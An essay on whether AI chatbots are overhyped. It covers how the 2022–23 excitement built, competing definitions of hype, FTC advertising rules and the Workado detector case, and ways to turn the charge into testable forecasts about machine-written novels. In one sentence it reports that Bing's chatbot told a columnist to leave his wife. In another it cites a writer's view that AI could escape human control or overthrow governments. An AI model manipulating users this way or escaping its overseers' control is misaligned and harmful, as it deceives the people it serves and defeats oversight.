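# Are AI chatbots overhyped? How to define the charge and test it

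## How chatbots came to be called overhyped

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to the questions and requests people type. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Within months prominent people in technology were calling it the start of a new age. Others called it overhyped, and people have had the same argument about nearly every chatbot since. They seldom say whose claims they mean, and much of the argument is between people judging different things.

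A chatbot is a language model that a company offers to the public as a conversation partner. A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, explained in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that the model captures which bits of words go with which other bits in the training text, and writes by repeatedly working out a likely next word. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, usually by operating other software. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives everyday examples: making purchases, writing code, sending emails and dealing with a customer.

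A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. The benchmark cited most often in arguments about hype comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR grades software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, the model's "50% time horizon", measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes to do them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the record was about five hours in January 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for a model. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours,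 though both are tenfold increases.

### The excitement after November 2022

Language models existed before 2022. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August of that year, and it flopped because it got facts wrong. According to *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), ChatGPT had the same fault, and OpenAI released it anyway. It had over a million users within days and 100 million by February 2023. The Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage picked up only in January and February 2023, when the news site BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Some journalists were uneasy about the coverage even then. The technology reporter Paris Martineau answered "Absolutely" when asked, about half a year after the launch, whether this was a hype cycle, the supposed pattern in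 which expectations of a technology soar, collapse and settle.

Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg, studied how the excitement had built up. The study covers November 2022 to August 2024 and draws on the websites of six chatbots, public statements by seventeen prominent technology figures, and 86 articles from the *New York Times*.

The companies' websites gave the first impression of chatbots. Bareis used an internet archive to recover old versions and found that ChatGPT's opening page invited visitors to "Ask me anything" and listed subjects it could help with. Meta's chatbot used almost the same words. At that stage ChatGPT could not look anything up; it could only generate likely text from patterns in its training data. Bareis calls this marketing "strategic ignorance", meaning that the companies presented a predictor of words as a store of knowledge. Three of the six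 sites, those of Google's Gemini, IBM's WatsonX and the French company Mistral's Le Chat, avoided exaggerated promises.

Technology figures created the sense of scale, through warnings as much as praise. Elon Musk wrote in December 2022 that ChatGPT was "scary good", and Bill Gates declared in March 2023 that AI was "as revolutionary as mobile phones and the Internet". An open letter that month called for laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and a second one that spring ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis treats these warnings as part of the hype, because they also presented chatbots to the public as the beginning of something immensely powerful, and points out that no company paused. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission quoted the second letter in her annual address.

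The *Times* presented these developments as a story with characters. In February 2023, its columnist Kevin Roose published a transcript in which Bing's chatbot told him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Other articles described an "arms race" among the technology giants. Bareis found that this battle metaphor came more from the *Times* than from the companies' chief executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him.

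The study is a useful account of how excitement spread, though it relies on one scholar's reading of the texts and a single newspaper, and it leaves out investment and share prices. Bareis found the seventeen figures partly by following their references to one another, so it is not surprising that they sound alike. More importantly, Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the outset and never checks what people said in 2023 against what the systems went on to do, so the study cannot establish whether the excitement was too great. Some of its technical criticisms are also out of date. Bareis notes that many chatbots have been able to consult the web since early 2025.

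### Who thinks what

The bluntest critics hold that the products do not do what their makers claim. The best known are Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* together. Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". She argues that a word's form is different from its meaning, but fluent speakers always meet the two together, so they read meaning into any well-formed sentence, including one from a program that has only ever modelled form. She also objects to what she calls "citations to the future", which excuse a product's faults by pointing to what the next version will do. Nobody, she says, accepts a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because a later one will do 50. She and Hanna see those who fear AI and those who celebrate it as similar, since both assume that an all-powerful AI is coming.

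The point about the car is fair against anyone who sells today's product on the merits of a future one. The argument from form and meaning is weaker than it looks, because how a program produces its output does not determine what the output is good for. A proof that passes a mechanical check is correct whether or not the program that wrote it understood it. This does not answer another of Bender's complaints, that a machine for producing words is no replacement for a teacher.

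Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, reaches a similar verdict with a different argument. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) grants that language models can speed up "small units of work", but complains that nobody can trust them to be right every time, even at things they mostly get right, and that the industry has spent over a trillion dollars to get this far. His own trials, which include half an hour spent repairing an add-on for his son's copy of Minecraft, are not much evidence about what professional programmers get from the same tools, but his objection about trust does not depend on those trials.

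Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are not allies of these critics, though they are often taken for them. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. It argues that how fast AI changes society depends on four stages: researchers improve the model, companies make products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may ignore it.

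Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also sharply criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The chart compares a free service with others that required an invitation or a subscription, and it ends before growth slowed. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users. But barriers to adoption can fall quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically.

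Many readers warmed to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought strange, because they had never predicted that progress would stall. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. This position is hard to prove wrong. They decline to describe the world of 2035 and call their thesis a very weak claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) made the position somewhat easier to test by adding that the framework holds unless some break occurs, for instance through AI systems that build better AI systems.

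*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) argues that over the previous eighteen months the public, professional forecasters and most AI researchers expected slower progress than occurred. It says only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were wrong. Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar admission in March 2026 about predictions less than two months old. But Todd's argument concerns what models can do and what AI companies earn. He agrees that large effects on economic output and employment have not appeared.

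Many people hold views between these camps. The philosophical blogger Dan Williams describes a "responsible" scepticism that accepts the rapid progress and doubts only the most dramatic forecasts of its consequences. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that such sceptics dispute the speed and scale of the change, but that their best arguments do not dispute its direction.

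### How two of them can both be right

Todd is mostly talking about capability, or what a system can do under stated conditions, while Zitron is talking about reliability, or how often it succeeds at a task it is capable of. The two can differ widely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison involves converting one index of capability into METR's hours, so the exact multiples are less certain than the gap itself. If Naam is even roughly right, a model can beat every forecast on a benchmark and still need supervision at work.

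Usefulness is a separate dispute, in which the sides agree that people use chatbots lightly but differ over why. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), observed that if people use a chatbot a couple of times a week at most, "it hasn't changed their life". OpenAI speaks of a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them, which Evans suspects is a way to avoid admitting that the product has not found its market. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute the light use to the ordinary slowness of learning, and an enthusiast could reply that people are missing out.

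Share prices confuse the debate further. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said of AI that "the models are not there". Roytburg (2025) reported the remark under the headline *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, which turned a judgement about software into a question about the stock market. Investors can overpay for a technology that works well. Six months later, with newer models on sale, Karpathy complained of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", and Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reported his view that many people had based their opinion on one session with the free version of ChatGPT. Axios also described "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. People can oppose a technology without thinking it overhyped, and some may oppose it because they think it is powerful.

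This is clearest among people who judge AI's danger. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI may be close to escaping human control. In *AI #195* (2026), he allowed that systems able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year. Bender and Hanna would call this hype. Mowshowitz could still accept most of what Zitron says about cost and unreliability and be just as afraid.

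An idea of chatbots formed in 2023 is now out of date. The leading models of December 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The length of software task that the best models complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams, and this year AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude has since helped cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. METR's researchers now have trouble keeping their tests hard enough. The full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving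 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Progress has been fastest where a machine can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, because developers can then train a model on its own successes and failures. It has been slower on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

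## Choosing a definition of hype

Whether any of this was hype depends on what the word means, and scholars who study hype disagree on how to define it. Some focus on the evidence behind a claim. Others focus on the machine it describes, the people who hear it, or the money and power that the excitement brings in. A chief executive's statement can be hype under one definition and harmless under another, so anyone who makes the charge has to choose a definition.

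### Evidence, machines and audiences

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives the strictest definition. It defines AI hype as any claim about performance, story about capabilities or description of a system that has neither empirical nor rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means a properly designed experiment that other researchers can reproduce, a result that holds outside the original setting, and wording that matches what the experimenters measured. Theoretical support means a proof from statistics or mathematics. Under this definition, a developer whose model does well on a multiple-choice benchmark may say so, but not that the model understands language.

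A critic can apply this definition on the day of an announcement. One of Thais's examples is BERT, an early language model that scored well on a test of following arguments. The researchers Niven and Kao then showed that the score came from statistical quirks in the test data. The score was genuine, but it didn't support the claim that BERT could follow an argument.

Applied to predictions, though, the definition counts nearly all of them as hype, since nobody can run a reproducible experiment on the future. Even a careful forecast with a margin of error would qualify. Thais calls the prediction that language models will soon replace many human writers "largely ungrounded" in their proven abilities, while granting that it is "entirely possible" because of who holds financial power. The definition works better if a claim is hype when it is stronger than the evidence available at the time.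 A forecaster who says something will probably happen then needs less evidence than one who says it is certain.

Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype as "the misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance". Under this definition, a claim is hype if it overstates what a machine can do, whatever the speaker's reasons for making it, so honest enthusiasts who are wrong are included. But applying the definition requires already knowing what the machine can do, which is usually what the two sides are arguing about.

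Placani is mainly interested in descriptions that make AI seem human. In one study, health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 patient questions. They rated 45% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against under 5% of the doctors'. Placani objects that empathy involves sharing another person's feelings. That is a good objection to a headline about a caring chatbot, but it doesn't undermine the study's finding, because the professionals were rating the answers rather than the chatbot itself.

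Neither definition gives much weight to the listener, who is central to Intemann's *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022). Intemann, a philosopher of science, thinks some exaggeration is unavoidable because every prediction goes beyond the evidence. It becomes hype when somebody exaggerates benefits, or the evidence for them, and the resulting enthusiasm undermines something the audience needs more, such as a realistic idea of the risks. A scientist may dwell on a project's promise in a grant application because expert reviewers can discount the optimism, but the same paragraph in a newspaper could mislead a patient.

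For Intemann, how much evidence a claim needs also depends on how much harm an error would do. In 2020, several presidents promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on a few small studies. Patients who needed the drug for lupus faced a shortage, and some people with COVID refused to join trials of other treatments.

Intemann also allows for hype by omission. Newspapers ran many stories about elite athletes who had platelet-rich plasma injections for injuries. Most of the stories omitted that science mostly did not support the treatment, though they never claimed that it did. Counting how often journalists mention risks would not catch such omissions. In one sample of articles on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, 61.4% discussed risks or uncertainties, but many focused on designer babies, a remote worry, and so gave readers a poor idea of the more immediate risks.

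This account explains why people resent hype, and an editor could use it. It is harder to use for scoring claims because, as Intemann accepts, two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what the audience needed. There is also less evidence than one might expect that hype damages scientists' credibility. In *The hype effect*, an experiment with 622 Americans who each watched one of ten videos about AI, stronger hype had little direct effect on how credible they found scientists. But a single clip is a poor test of whether hype gradually reduces credibility.

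### Money and power

Some writers care less about whether a claim is right than about its effects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) studies promises about AGI, a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype is short-lived and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" places its promises in an undefined future, where they are "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so they keep attracting attention and investment. Vagueness also makes it easier to recover from a failure, because promoters can rename a vague product or change what they expect of it, which is harder to do with a narrowly defined product such as insulin.

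An observer can check whether a promise has a date, whether its key term has a definition, whether the promoters change either one when it comes due, and whether the promise attracts money. These checks don't show whether the promise is exaggerated. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as the largest "sociotechnical fiction" of the day, but nobody can yet call a promise false if nobody can verify it.

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026) goes further, defining hype as industry-led "speculative narratives that portray AI as transformative, inevitable, and urgently necessary". It considers hype a problem "not because it misdescribes AI, but because it facilitates AI entrenchment". Entrenchment here means that power and resources collect in the AI industry, AI spreads rapidly through every sector, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes. Since a true claim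 could also be hype in this sense, a test of the charge would look at who won contracts, subsidies or favourable laws after the claim was made.

### The advertiser's rule

American advertising law has a simpler standard. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and a policy statement by the FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that anyone who states a fact about a product implies having grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the statement less if they knew there were none. A firm that says "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement mentions no particular evidence, the FTC decides how much is reasonable by considering the type of claim, the product, the harm from a false claim, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in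 the field would expect.

A firm that publishes a claim before it has supporting evidence has broken the law, even if later evidence shows that the claim is true. Good evidence found later may still persuade the FTC to drop the matter or write a narrower order. Falsity is a separate charge, for which the date of the evidence doesn't matter.

The FTC has applied the rule to AI. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate. The detector allegedly fell short because its model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The complaint charged both that the accuracy claim was false or misleading and that Workado lacked evidence for it when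 it made it.

The gap between 98% and 53% is large, but comparing the detector to a coin toss is imprecise. In the FTC's analysis, the 53% figure applies to AI-generated text outside academic writing, and the analysis does not give the rate at which the detector mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. A detector that caught half of the AI-generated texts and never mislabeled human writing would be much better than a coin toss.

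Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The FTC reported that its commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz gave the date of approval as 28 August 2025 in *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the order, Workado may make claims about such products only if it has competent evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence.

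The rule applies only to sellers' objective statements about what they sell, so it hardly applies to an essay on what AI will do by 2035 and doesn't apply to a critic's essay at all. Its way of dividing the question still works for both essays.

### Five claims

The definitions come apart most clearly on awkward cases. Five will do, all invented, though each has plenty of real relatives.

A founder with enthusiasm but no evidence announces that AI will solve a famous problem in mathematics within four years, and it does. A forecaster has ten years of records showing that the cost of a certain computation has fallen by about a third every year. The forecaster gives a 90% chance that it will fall again next year, but a fire at a chip factory raises the cost. A company publishes a genuine video of its agent booking a complicated holiday without help, and does not mention the attempts that failed.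 A campaigner writes that a chatbot already on sale could shut down a country's power grid by itself, though no test has shown anything like that. A sceptic says, without giving a reason, that no language model will ever write a good joke.

The table shows the verdict on each under the three definitions that concern the content of claims. Thais's definition is relaxed here so that a forecast can count as supported. The last two columns cover questions that the FTC treats separately.

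| Claim | Thais | Placani | Intemann | Enough evidence at the time? | Too high in the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's prediction | Hype | Not hype | Hype, if people relied on it | No | No |
| Forecaster's trend | Not hype | Hype | Not hype | Yes | Yes |
| Selected video | Hype in what it implies | Hype if the agent usually fails | Hype by omission | For one success, yes; for regular success, no | Depends on how often it works |
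| Campaigner's warning | Hype | Hype | Alarmism | No | Yes, if the chatbot cannot do it |
| Sceptic's "never" | Hype, read literally | Not hype | Not hype | No | No; possibly too low |

The table has no column for the definitions by Belsunces Gonçalves or by Chowdhary and colleagues because the cases lack the facts needed to apply them. A reader would need to know whether the prediction helped the founder raise money, or whether the campaigner's warning helped a large company obtain a law that kept smaller companies out.

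The founder's prediction came true, but the founder lacked reasons for it at the time, and an investor who had asked for them then would have been right to walk away. The forecaster, by contrast, made a prediction that failed. Someone who gives events a 90% chance should expect one in ten not to happen, so a single miss is almost no evidence about the quality of the forecasts. Only a long run of forecasts can show a bias in one direction.

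Suppose the agent in the video has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on each attempt. The chance that forty attempts all fail is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so a company that films forty attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one success to publish. It could publish the same video if the agent nearly always succeeded. The video therefore shows that the agent can book a holiday, but it is almost no evidence of how reliably the agent does so unless the company says how many attempts it made. The FTC would consider what a reasonable viewer takes the advertisement to mean, and a reasonable viewer assumes that the agent usually succeeds.

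People disagree most about whether an exaggerated warning counts as hype. Intemann uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated risks "alarmism", partly because a warning may need less evidence than a promise. Intemann gives the example of Patricia Hunt, a biologist who discovered in 1998 that BPA, a chemical that had leached from plastic cages and water bottles, was damaging her mice's eggs. Hunt warned the public about baby bottles on limited evidence, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning may have been reasonable because the possible harm was to infants.

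One can agree and still judge the claim separately from the stakes. The evidence from mice amply supported saying "This may harm babies, and we should stop using it until we know," but not "This harms babies." High stakes justify acting on a small probability, but they do not increase it. The campaigner with the power grid could have made a defensible statement about possible harm and the need for precaution, but instead stated the harm as fact.

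Inflated warnings can also benefit the people they are aimed at. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that well-meant protest may strengthen the "threat" narrative that technology leaders use to exaggerate what their products can do. This is a reason to count unsupported warnings as hype, as most people already do when the warning comes from a company, but not to dismiss warnings backed by evidence, whoever benefits from them.

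*VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts public talk about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, and treats "AI Doom" and "AI Denial" as separate categories from "AI Hype". A sceptic's claim that AI will never do something belongs with denial. Read literally, Thais's definition also counts it as hype, because it is an unsupported claim about capabilities. But "hype" ordinarily means overstatement, so it is clearer to call this an unsupported claim in the other direction. Either way, sceptics need evidence for their claims just as everyone else does.

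Events can refute a claim that something will "never" happen, but they can't confirm it. Nor can they refute an undated promise, because it could still come true later. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a new computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", a passage that LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) quote in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Programs now talk and write, but without a date and a rule for what counts, we can't say whether the Navy was right. Writing such rules in advance is the first step in turning a complaint about hype into a forecast.

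### Two verdicts

It makes sense to judge separately whether a claim was hype and whether it was an overestimate. A claim is hype if it was stronger than the evidence available when the speaker made it, and an overestimate if events proved it too high. The founder's claim was only hype and the forecaster's was only an overestimate, but a claim can be both. For example, Elon Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was "almost" a solved problem, and Thais notes that he has had to qualify such claims repeatedly since.

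Judging whether a claim was hype takes different evidence from judging whether it was an overestimate. We can judge hype at once, from a record of what people knew when the claim was made, but we have to wait to find out whether the claim was an overestimate. Combining the two into one verdict rewards boasters who were lucky and punishes careful people who were unlucky, and forecasters learn to say nothing definite.

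Much of the disagreement described in the previous section looks different once we separate outcomes from the grounds companies had for their claims. Todd argues that nearly everyone underestimated recent progress, which is a point about outcomes. Even if that is entirely right, a company that boasted without grounds in 2023 was still engaging in hype. Bareis showed that companies had presented a predictor of words as a store of knowledge, which is hype whatever the systems learned to do later. Todd and Bareis can therefore both be right, and neither has rebutted the other.

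Judging a claim by the evidence available when it was made is difficult in practice, because companies keep much of that evidence private. A claim that looks like bluster may rest on good results from a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. The FTC can demand those results. Everyone else can say only that the claim goes beyond anything the company has shown, and should say it in those words. This is still a fair complaint, because a company that wants to be believed can publish its tests.

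### The objection that accuracy is beside the point

Chowdhary and colleagues would consider much of this effort misplaced. They observe that most accounts treat inaccuracy as the problem and propose to teach people more about the technology. They instead recommend contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building the collective power to pursue other paths for AI. Their argument has some merit, because a company could describe its product accurately and still use that description to win a contract that nobody voted on. Fact-checking would not give the public a vote.

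Research on such disputes partly supports them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines how institutions resist people who challenge their AI systems. It finds that challengers who stay within a technical debate risk arguing on the institution's terms, and suggests widening the argument to due process and procedural rights. But it also reports that institutions often begin by denying harm, and concludes that challengers must systematically document what the systems do. Campaigners seem to have reached that view independently. The advice on "impact hype" in AI Now Institute's *Beyond Impact Lingo* includes demanding evidence and pointing out where results fall short of promises.

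So the two tasks are different, and the political one often depends on the factual one. A town deciding whether to allow a data centre has to settle the political questions of who should decide and who will pay, but it also needs to know whether the promised jobs are likely to appear, which is a factual question. If "hype" meant whatever entrenches the industry, people would no longer learn anything about AI from the statement that it is overhyped. This would also hurt the industry's opponents, because a company whose products do everything it says is harder to fight than one that exaggerates, and opposing it takes a different plan.

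Judging a claim only by who benefits from it also makes it too easy to dismiss. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, notes that a speaker can dismiss talk of powerful capabilities as a Silicon Valley "marketing ploy", and that many listeners find this convincing after scandals like the one at Theranos, the blood-testing company. Such talk is sometimes a ploy, but companies with something to sell also make true claims, so a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check what they say.

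### Words with a weak and a strong sense

A claim needs a single meaning before anyone can check it, and the vocabulary of AI makes this difficult. "Understands", "reasons" and "thinks" each have a weak sense, which describes something a program does, and a strong one, which describes a mind. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni use "glosslighting" to mean the trick of using a word with a narrow technical definition, letting the audience hear the everyday meaning, and going back to the definition if anyone objects.

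The best example in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* (Bender and Inie, 2026) is the word "reasoning". In a well-known paper, Wei and colleagues had models write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called "chain-of-thought" prompting. The paper leaves open whether the models were "actually" reasoning, but its title is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Later technical reports presented the method as a source of better "reasoning capabilities", and some software now has "thinking" in the name of the setting that turns it on. According to Bender and Inie, sellers routinely use such language and the media have largely gone along with it.

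For example, "this model can reason" can mean, in a weak sense, that the model gets more answers right when it writes out the steps. An experiment can support that claim, but the same experiment does not show the strong sense, that the model works things out as a person does. A speaker who moves between the two senses gets credit for the strong claim with evidence only for the weak one. LaCroix and colleagues add that nobody has to intend this, since it is enough that the audience will predictably hear the strong sense and that institutions reward the people who use the word.

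This complaint dates back to at least the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named parts of their programs things like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a meaningless label like G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part understood anything.

LaCroix and colleagues weaken their case with a table of plainer terms for researchers who speak to the press. They translate "reasoning" as multi-step pattern completion, or a search through statistical associations. This may be accurate, but it isn't neutral, because to most people it suggests something feeble. Sceptics also shift between meanings when they say that a program "doesn't really understand". They may mean that it has no inner grasp of what it writes, or that it will fail at tasks that need understanding, and they often treat an argument for the first as an argument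 for the second.

Naming the task, the conditions and the acceptable error rate therefore helps much more than replacing a grand word with a humble one. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* gives the example of a public body buying a system that can "see an apple". The public body would do better to specify the kind of image, the performance it requires and how many mistakes it will tolerate. Similarly, "understands contracts" could become "finds every clause that lets a tenant leave early, in leases of up to fifty pages, and misses no more than one in a hundred". An enthusiast and a sceptic who disagree about whether a program does that can test it without first agreeing on what understanding is.

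## Turning the charge into a forecast: the example of a novel

Even when the task is clear, nobody can show that "this program finds every early-exit clause in a lease" is wrong until someone specifies which program, how often it must succeed and by when. "Chatbots are overhyped" has the same problem. People who say it believe that someone else expects too much of chatbots and that events will show this. The charge can be proved wrong only if someone writes down both the expectation and the events that would count against it before the result is known.

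### The parts of a testable claim

The critic first has to say whose expectation is being tested. A critic who names nobody can always claim to be right, because someone always expected more than happened. Enthusiasts can do the same by pointing to people who expected less. Suppose a chief executive gives a 70% chance that something will happen by a certain date, and a critic gives 20%. If it happens, the executive gave that outcome 3.5 times the probability the critic did. If it doesn't, the critic gave that outcome about 2.7 times the probability the executive did. One such result is weak evidence, but it can be combined with results from other forecasts.

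The forecast also has to specify the system, because "AI" may mean a free chatbot, the best model on sale, an agent with software built for writing books, or something a laboratory has not released. A sceptic who has tried a free chatbot and an enthusiast who quotes results from an unreleased system can argue without disagreeing about any particular system.

The amount of human help matters just as much. A person might write a forty-page outline, have a chatbot draft each chapter ten times, pick the best drafts and rewrite the transitions between them. That person has produced a novel with AI, but has also done much of the hardest part, which is keeping chapter thirty consistent with chapter three. Unless the claim limits human help, nobody can tell how much of the novel is the chatbot's work.

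A claim that AI "can" write a novel also needs a success rate. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the claim is true in a sense, but somebody has to find the good one. If each novel is 80,000 words long, reading all thousand at 250 words a minute would take more than 5,000 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work.

People often forget the comparison group. Six contradictions in a machine's novel might be many or few, depending on what is typical of published novels of that length, so a critic can't call the novel incoherent from the count alone. Human novelists contradict themselves too. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, a thief takes Sancho Panza's donkey, and Sancho is later riding it again with no explanation of how he got it back. The choice of comparison also determines how hard the test is, since a machine's novel could be much better than the average unsolicited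 manuscript and still much worse than *Middlemarch*.

A forecast needs a deadline so that people don't wait forever for a result, and so that estimates for different dates aren't confused. Someone can, without contradiction, give an event a 10% chance by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2032, and a headline that drops the dates can make that person look like a sceptic or an enthusiast. The forecaster must also specify what has to happen before the deadline. Publishers often take a year or more to publish a finished manuscript, so a system could complete a fine novel in November 2029 and still miss an end-of-year deadline for producing a bestseller.

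Finally, someone has to judge whether the forecast came true, preferably a person with no stake in the result. Judges who know which book a machine wrote may rate it lower or higher for that reason. The two sides should also agree beforehand that if nobody runs the test, the forecast counts as void rather than false.

Thais doubted the prediction that language models will soon replace many human writers. The prediction doesn't specify how many writers, what kind of writing or how soon, so no outcome could settle it for either side.

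### Five forecasts about a novel

The prediction "AI will write a coherent novel" is still ambiguous, because "coherent" has at least two meanings. It may mean that the book never contradicts itself, or that it holds together as a story people want to follow. Many people who make the prediction mean instead that the book will sell or that critics will admire it. The five forecasts below separate these meanings.

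All five share some terms. The novel has at least 80,000 words. A person gives the system one paragraph of instructions, of at most 150 words. The system may then plan, draft, reread and revise for any length of time before the deadline of 31 December 2030. It may use any software its makers have prepared, as long as the software contains no plot or characters. People may correct spelling and punctuation but may not otherwise add, cut or rewrite anything. Both sides choose an arbitrator in advance, who sees a complete log of the writing and settles disputes.

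1. At least sixteen of twenty machine-written novels contain no more contradictions per 10,000 words than the second-worst of twenty published ones. Working novelists supply twenty prompts, and one system on sale to the public writes one book from each, with no second attempts. An organiser matches each book with a little-known novel of the same genre and similar length that a commercial publisher brought out in the previous five years. Three copy-editors read all forty without knowing which are which. A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true in the story and that the story does not explain, for instance by having a character lie. It counts if two of the three editors agree on it. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void.

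2. Readers finish the machine-written novels about as often as the published ones. Four thousand subscribers to a reading app, who have agreed to join a study that may include machine-written books, each receive one of the same forty novels at random in a genre they like. Every book carries an invented author's name. A reader finishes a book by reaching the last page within sixty days, at a speed at which a person could actually read. The forecast comes true if the share who finish is no more than five percentage points lower for the machine's books. It is void if nobody runs the study.

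3. A machine-written novel is among the year's fifty best-selling novels in romance, crime, fantasy or science fiction in the United States. A sales-tracking firm, which the two sides name in advance, counts paid copies in print and electronic form, leaving out bulk orders. The publisher may pick the book from any number of manuscripts and need not tell buyers who wrote it, but must give the arbitrator the log before the deadline. Otherwise the answer is no.

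4. A machine-written novel appears, at any rank, on one of the *New York Times*'s weekly bestseller lists for adult fiction. From the first day of sale, the cover and the publisher's online description name an AI system as the author of the text. The publisher may again choose among manuscripts. A listing marked with a dagger, the newspaper's sign that shops reported bulk orders, does not count.

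5. A machine-written novel wins the Booker Prize, the Pulitzer Prize for fiction, the National Book Award for fiction or the Hugo Award for best novel, and the judges know before they vote that a machine wrote it. The publisher may choose among manuscripts here too. If the rules of all four prizes exclude such books for the whole period, the forecast is void.

The first forecast compares the machine with the second-worst published book, a lenient standard that guards against bad luck. If a system were exactly as consistent as published novelists, and the editors' counts contained no ties, it would pass about 91% of the time. If half of its novels had more contradictions than that second-worst book, it would pass less than 1% of the time. A stricter rule, such as requiring the machine to beat its matched book in sixteen of twenty pairs, would fail a system that was only as good as people.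 The reading is feasible, since forty novels of 80,000 words would take each editor about 213 hours at 250 words a minute, or longer with note-taking.

The first forecast still has a loophole because a book in which almost nothing happens has little to contradict. The second forecast closes it, since bored readers stop reading. With 2,000 readers on each side, chance differences between readers would move the gap in finishing rates by more than about three percentage points only one time in twenty. Differences between books would add to that variation, and with only twenty books on each side they could matter a good deal.

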